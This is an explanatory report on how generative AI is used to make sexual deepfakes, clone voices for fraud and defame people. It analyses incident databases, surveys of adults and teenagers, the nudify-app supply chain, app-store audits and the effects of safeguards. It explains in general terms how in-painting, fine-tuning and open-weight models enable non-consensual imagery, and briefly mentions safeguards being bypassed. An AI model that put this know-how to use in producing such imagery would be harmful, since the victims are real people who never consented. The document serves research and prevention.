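# How generative AI is used to manipulate, defraud and defame individuals, and who is responsible

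## What can generative AI be used to do to a particular person?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of examples. Most people use it for ordinary work, but it can also put a real person's face on someone else's body, imitate their voice, forge a document about them, or hold a long conversation with them under an invented name. A "deepfake" is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) traces the word to late 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of female celebrities.

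### What the tools take in and put out

A text generator, or large language model, continues a piece of writing one fragment at a time by estimating what is likely to come next. In a chatbot, it answers messages, keeps to the persona the user sets, and writes fluently in dozens of languages.

An image generator makes a picture from a written description, a photograph, or both. Most use diffusion, in which the developer adds random noise to millions of pictures during training and the model learns to remove it. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture that fits the description. It can also redraw one part of a real photograph and leave the rest unchanged, which is called in-painting. People use in-painting to remove strangers from holiday pictures, but it also lets a user keep someone's face and change the rest. This is roughly how a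 photograph of a clothed person becomes a sexual deepfake, which shows a real person nude or in a sexual act and is made without that person's consent.

A voice generator uses a short recording of a person to read a script aloud in that person's voice. A video generator turns a description, a still picture or existing footage into a clip, often with speech. Some versions run live. *AI Incident Roundup*, a digest of new entries in the public AI Incident Database, lists a case in which scammers reportedly used real-time deepfake video on WhatsApp to pose as the chief executive of Veriff, an identity-verification company (Atherton, 2026).

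Face-swapping took much more work in 2017 than it does now. The software had to learn two particular faces from scratch, so users needed hundreds or thousands of pictures of the target, a powerful graphics card, patience with amateur software, and hours or days of computing. It could only put a new face on an existing video. Celebrities were the natural targets because there was so much footage of them. Tools in 2026 use models that have already learned general patterns in faces, bodies and voices, so they usually need only one photograph or a short recording of speech, and they produce a result in seconds or minutes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis of research by an international group of experts, many such tools are free or cheap, require no technical expertise and can be used anonymously. Anyone with a photograph online could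 now be targeted, even by a schoolchild with a phone.

The output has also become hard to tell from the real thing. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which people, after a five-minute conversation, mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o model for human writing 77% of the time, and another in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Those tests used systems older than the best ones of late 2026. Fakes that combine picture, sound and text seem easier to catch than text or sound alone, but they are still hard to catch. In another study, participants correctly identified only 10.7% of AI-generated videos, and 21.6% when the videos carried warning labels. For some purposes, realism hardly matters. A sexual deepfake can humiliate a person even when viewers know it is fake.

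### The kinds of harm

Bengio and colleagues divide the harms that fake content does to individuals into defamation, fraud, blackmail and psychological abuse, and discuss sexual imagery under a separate heading.

In law, defamation is a false statement of fact, made to others, that damages a person's reputation. With generative AI, the statement is often a picture. In April 2026, according to Atherton, an apparently AI-altered image suggested inappropriate conduct between two politicians in Kosovo's parliament. Atherton also lists cases of fraud and blackmail. In May 2026, scammers reportedly cloned a young woman's voice and used it in a fake kidnapping call to defraud her mother in the San Francisco Bay Area. In Egypt, a court reportedly convicted a man of blackmailing a relative with sexual content he had fabricated with AI.

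Psychological abuse covers fakes whose main purpose is to hurt the person they depict. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes harassers who generated clips of voice actors' imitated voices reading out the actors' home addresses, and shared them online. Fakes are also used for sexual abuse. Two male students at a high school in Taichung, Taiwan, made and distributed sexual deepfakes of nearly 20 female classmates, according to a May 2026 entry in an OECD database.

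The kinds overlap, as the Egyptian case shows, and the scheme leaves some cases out. It describes fakes of a real person, but the victim may be someone else. In the kidnapping call, the fake used the daughter's voice and the mother lost the money. Sometimes the fake depicts no victim at all. Atherton also lists a four-year campaign of catfishing, or deception under a false online identity, in which the perpetrator reportedly used AI-generated images against a Welsh teenager. Bengio and colleagues cover this sort of manipulation in a separate section. They find good experimental evidence that AI can change people's minds, but much weaker evidence of how often anyone uses it that way outside the laboratory.

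### How researchers have counted the cases

Marchal and colleagues, from Google's research laboratory DeepMind and two other Google units, made an early attempt to sort real cases. They collected media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, using a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, along with a manual keyword search. After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, they had 191 cases. Two of the researchers read each report and labelled the tactics involved and, where they could guess it from the report, the goal.

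In nearly nine in ten cases, people used the tools' ordinary features and did not attack the software itself. The most common tactic was impersonating a real person, which received 56 labels, including 28 for audio and 21 for video. Sexual imagery of adults received 24 labels, and sexual imagery of children received 10. The most common goal was influencing public opinion (27%), followed by making money from products or services (21%), scams and fraud (18%) and harassment (6%).

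The percentages are shares of 249 pairings of a tactic with a goal, because a single case could involve several. Much of what a victim would call abuse is counted under goals other than harassment. Of the 22 pairings that involved sexual imagery of adults, 11 fell under profit, since the perpetrators sold the images or charged for making them, and only 8 under harassment. The data are also dated, since they end in March 2024 and most of the tools in them accepted only typed instructions.

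Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), at Carnegie Mellon University, assembled a larger set of incidents for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. From the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, two catalogues whose editors review each submission, they picked out by hand the 499 incidents that involved generative AI. Two of the researchers coded each incident for the type of output, the people harmed, the harm, and what went wrong. Text systems accounted for 219 incidents, image systems for 93, video for 76 and audio for 49, and the other 62 were mixed.

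In 301 of the 499 cases, the problem was how someone used the system rather than how a company had designed, built or released it. Malicious use figured in 198 cases, or about 40%, and hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact) in 56. Most of the people harmed had never used the system. In the largest category of harm, mainly impersonation, that was true in all but one case.

An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the opposite, that most of the harm fell on the system's own user. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself. They are probably mostly right, though the earlier team used a language model to classify the incidents, which may explain some of the difference. If the finding holds, it matters for the question of responsibility, because the user benefits while a third party is harmed, and developers have little commercial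 reason to protect people who are not their customers.

When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the coders assumed the worst case, so the 499 include harms that may not have happened.

The largest counts come from the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The monitor automatically gathers news articles and groups those about the same event. It held about 14,276 entries in April 2026 and about 19,565 in early December. It covers all AI and counts events broadly. The December entries include a Dutch company's copyright suit against OpenAI and a warning from Elon Musk about human extinction. Ground News' *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket* relays a Statista chart of the monitor's data on fakes and other generated content, which shows about 50 incidents a month in early 2020, over 200 in early 2024 and nearly 500 by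 January 2026. These figures are third-hand, but a chart of the same data in Bengio and colleagues also shows a rise. TIME used a tool that sorts incidents by type of risk and found an eightfold rise since 2022 in reports of malicious actors using AI.

### Why the counts mislead

A rising line on a chart of media-reported AI incidents reflects both more abuse and more journalism about AI, and nobody can cleanly separate the two. The OECD warns on its own page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) therefore tracks how coverage shifts among 14 themes.

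Editors' choices also shape the catalogues compiled by hand. Atherton added 148 entries to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026, including 27 on scams and impersonation and 12 on synthetic sexual abuse. One cluster concerned Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed some election deepfakes there and searched the local press for older ones. Atherton says that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs.

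Some victims never appear in public reports. A deepfake of a head of government makes the news in several countries, but the press usually does not cover a deepfake of a dental nurse that a former boyfriend sent to her colleagues, and she may prefer that. Bengio and colleagues note that embarrassment and fear of further harm keep both individuals and institutions from reporting.

The worst problem may be that a single entry can cover very different amounts of harm. The OECD's entry for the Taichung case covers nearly 20 victims, while another covers more than 2,500 AI-made or altered items from Brazil's 2026 elections, over 1,100 of them deepfakes. Entry 1500 in the AI Incident Database covers hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography that a New Jersey man allegedly published.

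When the study came out, 404 Media, a technology news site whose articles were among those in the Google dataset, objected that a study built on press reports probably gets the direction right but greatly understates the scale. One of the site's stories was about a person who sold sexual deepfakes through the payment platform Patreon and had made 53,190 images of celebrities. The same story mentioned two other makers, and the site's reporters had found more since. The site said they could not write up every case because they would have time for nothing else.

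Marchal and colleagues had conceded a different bias in the press, that journalists favour the sensational, so some kinds of misuse may be over-represented. Sexual deepfakes may take up too large a share of the catalogues' entries even if those entries capture only a tiny fraction of the images. The catalogues are good evidence of what people do with these tools and who gets hurt, but poor evidence of the numbers involved.

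### What a survey adds

Surveys can measure victimization without relying on press coverage. In May and June 2023, Umbach and colleagues had the polling company YouGov question 16,693 adults in ten countries, including Australia, South Korea, Mexico, Poland and the United States. Of those surveyed, 2.2% reported being victims of "deepfake pornography" since turning 18 (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 2.6%). Australia had the highest reported rate, at 3.7%.

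In the survey, 2.2% of respondents reported at least one of three experiences: someone had made an intimate deepfake of them (1.2%), had posted or sent one (1.3%), or had threatened to do so (1.2%). Some people reported more than one. Another figure, 1.8%, is the share who admitted to doing at least one of these things to someone else. The 2.2% total is often misreported. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, give it as the share who said someone had generated intimate images of them.

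Even 1.2% would mean millions of adults in those ten countries, whereas the Google dataset contains only a few dozen sexual-image cases. The true number could be higher, because the questions covered only videos, not the still images that most "nudify" apps produce, and because victims who have never seen the fake cannot report it. It could also be lower, because at such low rates a few careless or joking answers change the result a good deal, although YouGov did screen for bots and people who rushed. In a later analysis of the survey, *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), almost a quarter of respondents had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse, most often a threat, and digitally altered images were the least common form. The survey took place in mid-2023, before the cheapest and fastest of today's tools were available.

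### "Documented" and "plausible"

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* defines an incident as an event in which AI has led to actual harm, and a hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. From here on, "documented" describes harm that has occurred, and "plausible" describes harm that could plausibly occur.

A harm counts as documented when court records, official findings, survey answers or specific news reports show that someone did it to real people and used AI to do it. Often the use of AI has not been shown. Many titles in the AI Incident Database contain the word "purportedly" because nobody has examined the recording. A mother who hears her daughter sobbing on the phone cannot tell a cloned voice from an accomplice with a similar voice, so the fraud is documented but the cloning is only plausible. A lawsuit or criminal charge documents only an accusation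 unless it leads to a finding or an admission.

A harm is also called plausible if experiments or known capabilities show that it is possible but no case has been confirmed. For example, researchers have warned that deepfakes may undermine the evidence courts rely on, and that warning alone is enough to call the harm plausible. Neither "documented" nor "plausible" indicates how common a harm is. One conviction is enough to document a harm, and a harm with no confirmed cases may still be common if its victims seldom find out.

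## How does an ordinary photograph become a sexual deepfake?

Software that "undresses" someone in a photograph joins their real face to an invented body. It models that body on the many bodies in the pictures it was trained on, because it cannot recover what the clothes hid.

### How the software makes the picture

To train a diffusion model, a developer's program takes a captioned picture and mixes random noise into it:

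noisy picture = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

The picture is almost clean when a is close to 1 and almost all static when a is close to 0. The model estimates the noise, and the program compares that estimate with the noise it actually added. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with the next picture, many millions of times. A finished model often needs a few dozen rounds of estimating and removing noise to make a picture. The early rounds set the layout, and the later ones add texture such as skin and hair. A written description guides every round, because the model learned from captions which words go with which pictures.

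In-painting starts from noise only in the area the user wants redrawn. The model takes in the surroundings at every round, so the new part matches the pose, light and skin tone. But a model can only fill the gap with the kinds of things it learned from its training images. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) mentions a 2019 undressing app, built on an older kind of model, that failed on pictures of men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women.

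Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new pictures. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper et al., 2025) reports that a technique released in September 2022 needed only three to five photographs of a person. The model learns to connect a made-up label with that person's face, and can then draw the person in any scene a user describes. Unlike in-painting, which alters an existing photograph, a fine-tuned model can produce any number of new ones. The result often fits into a small add-on file, so one skilled person can do the fine-tuning and thousands of unskilled people can download the file and combine it with the original model.

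Video models remove noise from a whole sequence of frames together, so that a face stays the same from one frame to the next.

### The two releases of 2022

In 2022, two companies released image generators that could turn a sentence into a near-photographic picture. They made opposite choices about safeguards, the measures that make a model less likely to produce harmful output.

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April and kept the model on its own servers, so people could send it descriptions but not download it. The company reported that it had filtered sexual images out of the training data. It also blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the generated images and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual content past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual deepfakes of particular people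 at scale.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run or alter it outside the company's control. Its training data came from LAION-5B, a loosely curated collection of web images that contained pornography and, as a researcher showed in 2023, images of child sexual abuse. The model came with a filter against sexual output, which users could switch off on their own computers, and a user agreement, which Stability AI had no practical way to enforce.

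Within months, people had formed online groups to make sexual deepfakes with it, at first mostly of celebrities. Fine-tuning on a few photographs, in-painting and simple interfaces then let people make them of private individuals too. Graphika, a network-analysis company, counted more than 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers of such images in September 2023.

The contrast does not prove that open weights caused the abuse, because the two releases also differed in training data, filters and user accounts, and comparing only two models cannot show how much each difference contributed. Misuse of an open model is also easier to observe, because its users discuss it in public forums, whereas much of the evidence about misuse of DALL-E 2 would be in OpenAI's own logs. A closed model's restrictions also depend on its owner. xAI's closed Grok model produced thousands of sexualised images of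 real women around the turn of 2026.

Stability AI's later models allow a closer comparison because the company released all of them with open weights. It filtered adult content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. After users complained, it appears to have dropped the filtering for the next generation, SDXL, released in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues searched the most popular site for sharing adapted models and found at least 179,345 hits for sexual content made with the first generation, 128 for the second and at least 300,000 for SDXL. The number of adapted models tagged as sexual fell from 37,075 for the first generation to 186 for the second, then rose to 19,015 for SDXL.

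Filtering seems to have had a more modest effect than those figures suggest, because people abandoned the filtered model for nearly everything. The first generation had 49 sexual adaptations for every 100 ordinary ones, and the second had 20. Those ratios imply about 76,000 ordinary adaptations of the first generation and fewer than 1,000 of the second. Relative to ordinary adaptations, sexual ones fell by a factor of about two and a half. The earlier model was still available, and some users wrote that they had left the newer one because it could not produce sexual images. Others complained that it was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, and Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design may have played a part.

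### Which video models people use

Kamachee and colleagues see the pattern of 2022 repeating with video. They began with the ten families of general-purpose open-weight video models that had more than 10,000 monthly downloads in October 2025 on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models. They looked through more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but few let them count anything, so they settled on six Reddit forums (three ordinary, three sexual), the site for sharing adapted models, and an archive that people had set up to keep material the site might delete.

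On Reddit, the researchers searched for each model's name and recorded the number of results. On the sharing site and the archive, they counted models with the sexual-content filter off and then on, and treated the difference as the number of sexual models. They found sexual videos on the sharing site by using explicit search terms. They then calculated each family's share of the sexual results and its share of the ordinary ones. The table gives five of the ten families, with the sexual share first.

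| Model family | Mentions on Reddit | Adapted models | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% / 16% | 62% / 41% | 94% / 91% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% / 24% | 8% / 9% | no figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% / 9% | 16% / 24% | 5% / 3% |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% / 11% | 6% / 3% | 1% / 6% |
| Mochi 1 | 0.2% / 4% | 0.7% / 14% | no figure |

Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the only model family that accounts for a larger share of sexual content than of ordinary content on all three measures. Kamachee and colleagues also list Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately sexual, though each has a larger sexual share on only one measure. Even Wan's shares of sexual and ordinary videos differ little, because people on that site use it for almost everything. A few open-weight models dominate sexual AI video in these communities, but the ranking below Wan is much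 less certain.

The larger weakness is that the team counted sexual content of all kinds rather than sexual deepfakes specifically, because searching for deepfakes would have meant looking for abusive and possibly illegal images. They assumed that people who make sexual content use the same models as people who make deepfakes, which nobody has tested directly. Sexual content in general includes cartoons, invented people and adults who agreed to take part. The team mention the cartoons, and report that none of the models they examined seemed to specialise in them. Search hits are also an imprecise measure, since a forum post that names a model may be a complaint about it.

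Other evidence does show that people make abusive videos with AI. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported a 26,362% rise in photorealistic AI videos of such abuse between 2024 and 2025. A rise that large means the charity found very few in 2024.

### From a portrait to circulation

An abuser relies on more than the model. Ding and colleagues sorted the technologies involved into 11 categories, drawing on more than a hundred papers, news investigations, laws and technical documents. Suppose a woman posts a portrait of herself on a social network, and an acquaintance wants a sexual deepfake of her.

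Most of the work behind a sexual deepfake is done before its maker chooses a photograph. Researchers compile the training datasets, and even general ones such as LAION-5B contain pornography, some of it published without consent. A company trains a generative model on such data. If it releases the weights, hobbyists adapt the model and upload their versions to developer platforms, where programmers share code and models. By one count, these platforms hosted almost 35,000 adaptations for making deepfakes, most of them sexual.

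He may know nothing of this. He could ask for help in a deepfake creation community, of which the first famous one, on Reddit, had over 90,000 subscribers when the company banned it in 2018. Many of its members simply moved elsewhere. He could also use a search engine. An audit of Google, Yahoo and Bing in 2025 found that obvious queries led to at least one nudify app within the first 20 results. (A nudify app is a website, app or chat service that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual deepfake.)

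Advertising platforms may show AI nudifiers to someone who would otherwise have to search for them. *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, published in September 2026 by Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, counted 11,336 such ads on Facebook and Instagram since February. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but the ads had reached millions of users. App stores offer the tools directly.

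A nudify app is an interface, which puts a simple page in front of a model. A user uploads a portrait and gets the deepfake within minutes. General chatbots are interfaces too, and WIRED reported in December 2025 that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to turn photographs of clothed women into images of them in bikinis.

If he wants more than the free sample, he pays by card or cryptocurrency through a payment processor. The app also depends on companies that supply hosting, web addresses and log-ins, which Ding and colleagues call critical service providers. They cite an Indicator audit of 85 nudify websites, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and Google provided a quick sign-in for 53. The last category is distribution channels, the social networks and sites dedicated to sexual deepfakes where he can post the picture.

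The map shows where someone could intervene, and one case suggests that losing a single supplier can shut down a major site. In May 2025 the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, which had over 650,000 users, closed permanently after an unnamed service provider cut it off. But the map does not show how much abuse passes through each part, or which models nudify apps run on. The apps do not disclose their models, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that has identified them. Kamachee and colleagues credit open-weight models and the tools around them with making dozens of these apps possible. That is likely, because anyone can easily adapt an open model, but it remains an inference.

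### What the app stores offered

Apple and Google both prohibit apps that undress people. *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, a January 2026 audit by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, tested how well they enforce the rule. The group's staff searched both stores, added apps from a list shared by the broadcaster CNBC, and tried the apps' free features on AI-generated pictures of fictional women. They found 64 apps that could show a woman naked, half-naked or in minimal clothing. Google's store had 55 of them and Apple's had 47, with 38 in both. After CNBC's enquiries, Apple said it had removed 28, and Google removed 31.

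The removals did not last, or had little effect. In April, the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reported that both stores ran advertisements for nudify apps in their search results and suggested other searches that would find them. It counted 31 such apps rated suitable for minors. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), the group's staff set up four accounts in October for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two of them with parental controls, and reached 135 apps. Both companies had blocked the most obvious search terms, but more innocent ones worked. The age limits failed because both stores base them on what developers report about their own apps.

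EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the 135 apps include some that could only add a bikini or lingerie, and that the group did not specify how many could produce full nudity. Apple objected to calling some of the photo editors nudify apps. The test measured what a 13-year-old boy could download, but could not measure how many boys that age download such apps.

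Still, researchers at Cornell and Georgetown asked a stricter question and got a similar result. They tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand for a working paper, which Indicator describes in *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. They could make sexual deepfakes with 109 of the apps, and 16 more refused only some of the attempts.

Some of these developers probably never thought about nudity, but others plan for it. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that pose as harmless tools and reveal a deepfake interface after installation. A reviewer who checks such an app only before it goes on sale will miss that interface. Apple removed 19 of the apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). In October, Apple had tightened its rule against hidden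 features and added an explicit ban on apps that generate intimate images without consent.

### How much money is involved

Published figures for the nudify business differ about a hundredfold. In *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Mantzarlis (2025) estimated that it was worth up to $36 million a year. The Tech Transparency Project reported $3.9 billion in revenue and 5.5 billion downloads for the 135 apps it examined.

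The larger figure is the total those apps have ever earned from all their users. Downloads average about 40 million per app, so the list must include some very popular photo and video editors, and presumably most of their customers never use them to create nude images of anyone. The 64 apps on the same group's January list had earned $117 million in total, and the figure rose to billions because the later list was different and longer. The $36 million is therefore the better guide to what dedicated nudify services take in, though it dates from July 2025 and is an upper estimate, which Ding and colleagues misquote as "over $36 million".

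The best recent figure for visits to nudify websites comes from Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, which reported more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. The number of victims can't be calculated from this figure, because one person can visit many times and a visit may produce no images or several. The figure does show that demand held steady through a year in which the largest distribution site closed.

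### What the safeguards prevent

Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning to draw naked bodies well. This is especially useful for open-weight models because users cannot switch it off. They can train the missing ability back in, which takes effort and some skill, but one person can do it and share the file. Studies that Ding and colleagues cite also found that models could still generate images of child sexual abuse after filtering, perhaps because a model can combine things it learned separately. Companies also differ in how well they filter. Alibaba states in one sentence of its report on Wan 2.1 that it filtered all its training data for sexual content, yet Wan became the favourite model for sexual video.

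A developer can also train a finished model to lose an ability. Most methods are easily undone, but one from 2025 withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten developers of open video models and found none that reported trying it. They wrote to all ten and got one short reply.

Refusals and output filters work only when the company, not the user, runs the software, but in those cases they can stop a casual user at little cost. One "dress-up" app in the January audit blurred a nude picture and displayed a warning, then let the user tap to see it anyway. After the Tech Transparency Project asked about this, the developer quickly released an Android update with stronger detection. Another app in the audit filtered unevenly, refusing a request for nudity on an iPhone but fulfilling the identical request on Android.

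Removing models from sharing sites makes them harder to find but doesn't delete copies people already have. In spring 2025, under pressure from payment processors and new regulations, the main site for adapted models banned any that imitate real people. 404 Media called this a major blow to the makers of sexual deepfakes. Users then saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite requests to remove them.

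Defenders of open release can reply that barriers achieve little because determined people will always get through. Kamachee and colleagues answer with evidence from online piracy, where removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though the pirated copies were still online. The analogy is helpful but loose, because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it legally, while a man who wants a sexual deepfake of a colleague has no lawful alternative. He may give up more readily than the pirate, or search harder.

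The history of the technique is probably better evidence. When face-swapping still took a lot of footage and patience, most of the known victims were famous. Cases in schools in many countries followed in 2023, after general-purpose models had removed most of that work. Press attention and other things also changed in those years, but the spread to private victims is hard to explain without the drop in effort. If making deepfakes easier drew in so many casual abusers, making it harder should deter some of them. Nobody has yet measured how many by counting victims before and after a ban or a filter, and new safeguards can't reach the 2022 models still on people's computers.

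## How common are sexual deepfakes among schoolchildren, and what happens afterwards?

The best survey evidence suggests that about 6% of American teenagers know that someone has made a sexual deepfake of them. Other circulating figures are as high as 55%. Much of the gap comes from differences in the survey questions, which news stories tend to leave out when they report the figures.

### What the surveys asked

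Five sets of figures come up repeatedly. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on technology, surveyed 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 in late 2025 for *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). Steel's *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026) covers 557 people aged 13 to 17, surveyed in January 2025. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) gives results from 11 countries. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) asked American students, teachers and parents what they had heard about at their own schools.

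| Source | Question, in short | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Thorn | Has anyone made a deepfake nude of you? | 6% |
| Steel | Has anyone made an AI nude of you without permission? | 36.3% |
| Steel | Have you used a nudify tool on your own picture? | 55.3% |
| Common Sense Media | Have you seen sexual content you believed was AI-made? | 44% |
| Common Sense Media | Have you made any, or do you know someone who has? | 18% |
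| UNICEF | Did anyone make a sexual deepfake of you in the past year? | up to 4%, by country |
| CDT | Have you heard of a sexual deepfake of someone at your school? | 15% |

The 44% is the share of teenagers who had seen such content, most of them by accident. It mostly showed fictional characters, strangers or celebrities. About 11% of all teenagers (24% of those who had seen any) had seen content showing themselves or someone they knew, and about 5% (11% of those who had seen any) had seen themselves. The 18% is also a broad measure, because the content could be a cartoon. Only 8% had made any themselves.

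CDT's 15%, which K-12 Dive translates into 2.3 million high-school students, is the share of students who had heard of a case. One image in a school of a thousand can lead hundreds of students to answer yes. Answers based on hearsay are still useful for following a trend, and according to Common Sense Media the figure was 12% in CDT's 2025 report. The three-point drop may be noise, but the figures don't suggest a sharp rise.

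### Why one survey is so far from the rest

Steel's 55.3% refers to teenagers who said they had used a nudify tool on a picture of themselves. A summary sheet, *Prevalence of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sexualized Image Interactions by Adolescents* (2025), states this clearly, but a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima left it out, so a reader could easily think that half of all teenagers had used such a tool on a classmate. Steel's figure for victims, 36.3%, is harder to explain because it is six times Thorn's, although the two surveys were only three months apart.

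Who took part may account for some of that. Steel recruited through a commercial panel and let parents read the whole questionnaire before deciding. Of the 9,098 parents who saw the form, 967 agreed. Of the 936 participants who then went ahead, 264 were outside the 13-to-17 age range, which was unexpected because the panel was chosen to supply that age group. Steel excluded them and everyone who failed the attention checks, but the remaining participants came from the same pool.

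Some of the answers also look odd. Steel found no significant difference between younger and older teenagers, or between those who answered alone and the fifth who had a parent present. Careless clicking would produce both patterns. It would also inflate the rates, because four of Steel's five possible answers, which ranged from never to regularly, count as a yes, so someone clicking at random would be recorded as a victim 80% of the time. But if Thorn's 6% were the true rate, about two in five respondents would have had to click at random to produce 36.3%, which seems too many for the checks to miss. Some teenagers may also have understood "nudification tools" more broadly than Steel meant. A meta-analysis that Steel cites estimated that 14.8% of adolescents create real sexual images of themselves, and it would be surprising if nearly four times as many had made fake ones.

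Thorn's 6% is the best estimate of how many pupils are targeted, at least in the United States. The question specifies the act and the victim, and the only possible answers were "yes", "no" and "prefer not to say". The rate was also 6% among the 724 respondents aged 13 to 17, though sampling error alone means the true figure for that group could be from about 4% to 8%. Common Sense Media's 5% is close, although it includes pictures that teenagers had made of themselves.

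In both surveys, boys were at least as likely as girls to report such images of themselves. In Thorn's survey, 7% of boys and 5% of girls under 18 did so, a difference small enough to be chance. Yet the victims in press reports are overwhelmingly girls. Some of the boys may have been joking, some had made the picture themselves, and some may have been blackmailed by strangers.

UNICEF's best-known figure, 1.2 million children in a year, must be a projection from survey answers, because UNICEF could not have interviewed that many children. UNICEF presents the figure as a minimum and says the rate was 1 in 25 in some of the 11 countries surveyed. Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) applies that rate to all 11.

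As in the survey of adults, victims who never learn that an image exists are not counted. In Thorn's survey, 27% of those who admitted making a deepfake nude of someone else said they had never shown it to anybody, though this percentage is rough because only 24 people admitted making one.

### The map and the hotline

WIRED and Indicator searched for published cases. Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* counts 88 incidents in 28 countries. WCBM's summary of the WIRED article lists nearly 30 cases since 2023 in North America, more than 20 in Europe, more than 10 in South America, and a dozen in Australia and East Asia combined. One North American case had more than 60 alleged victims.

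Many of the articles behind the map gave no number of victims, so 640 is a minimum even for the incidents it includes. The map also leaves out every case that a school settled quietly. Like the other counts built on press reports, it can't be used to calculate a rate. CDT's figures imply that there are about 15 million high-school students in the United States, and 6% of them would be around 900,000 victims in that country alone.

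The steepest rise is in figures from the CyberTipline, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children's hotline for suspected child sexual abuse material. AI-related reports rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, and the Associated Press's *The Rise of Deepfake Cyberbullying Poses a Growing Problem for Schools* (2025) gives 440,000 for the first half of 2025. The Associated Press describes these figures as numbers of images and Global Issues describes them as numbers of cases, but the hotline's basic unit is the report, which can contain one file or many.

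An AI-related report need not involve a deepfake. A company that scans the pictures it has collected for training a model may find and report old photographs of real abuse, and those reports aren't evidence of what pupils do. Neither the Associated Press nor Global Issues breaks the totals down by source, so the share that came from such scans isn't known from their figures, though it could well be large. The annual pace of reports rose about 13-fold between 2024 and early 2025, while CDT's share of students who had heard of a case at school fell slightly. A change in teenagers' behaviour almost certainly couldn't produce a jump that large, but a change in what a few big companies report could.

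### How an image moves through a school

The maker nearly always knows the victim. WIRED's *The Deepfake Nudes Crisis in Schools Is Much Worse Than You Thought* describes a pattern in which a boy saves a girl's picture from Instagram or Snapchat and runs it through a nudify app. Most of the 24 makers in Thorn's study found their tools through social media or a search engine, and 70% had downloaded one from an app store.

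Common Sense Media asked teenagers who had shared AI sexual content, or knew someone who had, how it spread. They named posts that disappear after viewing (55%), private group chats (48%) and direct messages (45%), and 37% said people had shown it around in person at school, which platforms can do little about. In Hingham, Massachusetts, a boy put a deepfake of a middle-school girl on Snapchat, and other children took screenshots and passed them around in the hallways, according to the girl's mother.

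Makers often give petty reasons. One 14-year-old told Thorn he wanted revenge on someone who had bullied him, a 15-year-old said he was curious, and others mentioned a dare or sexual arousal. Fowler's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* quotes the researcher Debby Herbenick, who sees the same mixture of flirtation, curiosity and harassment that earlier studies found in teenage sexting. Unlike most sexting, however, deepfakes don't start with the person shown choosing to send a picture. Among the makers in Thorn's research, 26% had sent the result to the person it showed.

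Sexual deepfakes look real, so victims have trouble proving they are fake. Sergio Alexander of Texas Christian University told the Associated Press that they often go viral and then resurface, so the distress starts again. The federal Take It Down Act now requires platforms to remove reported images, but families complain that it doesn't reach copies on other pupils' phones. In Iowa, boys paid a website $29.99 and targeted about 50 students with deepfakes. One of those students found the boys' glances in the hallways so disturbing that she now takes her classes online.

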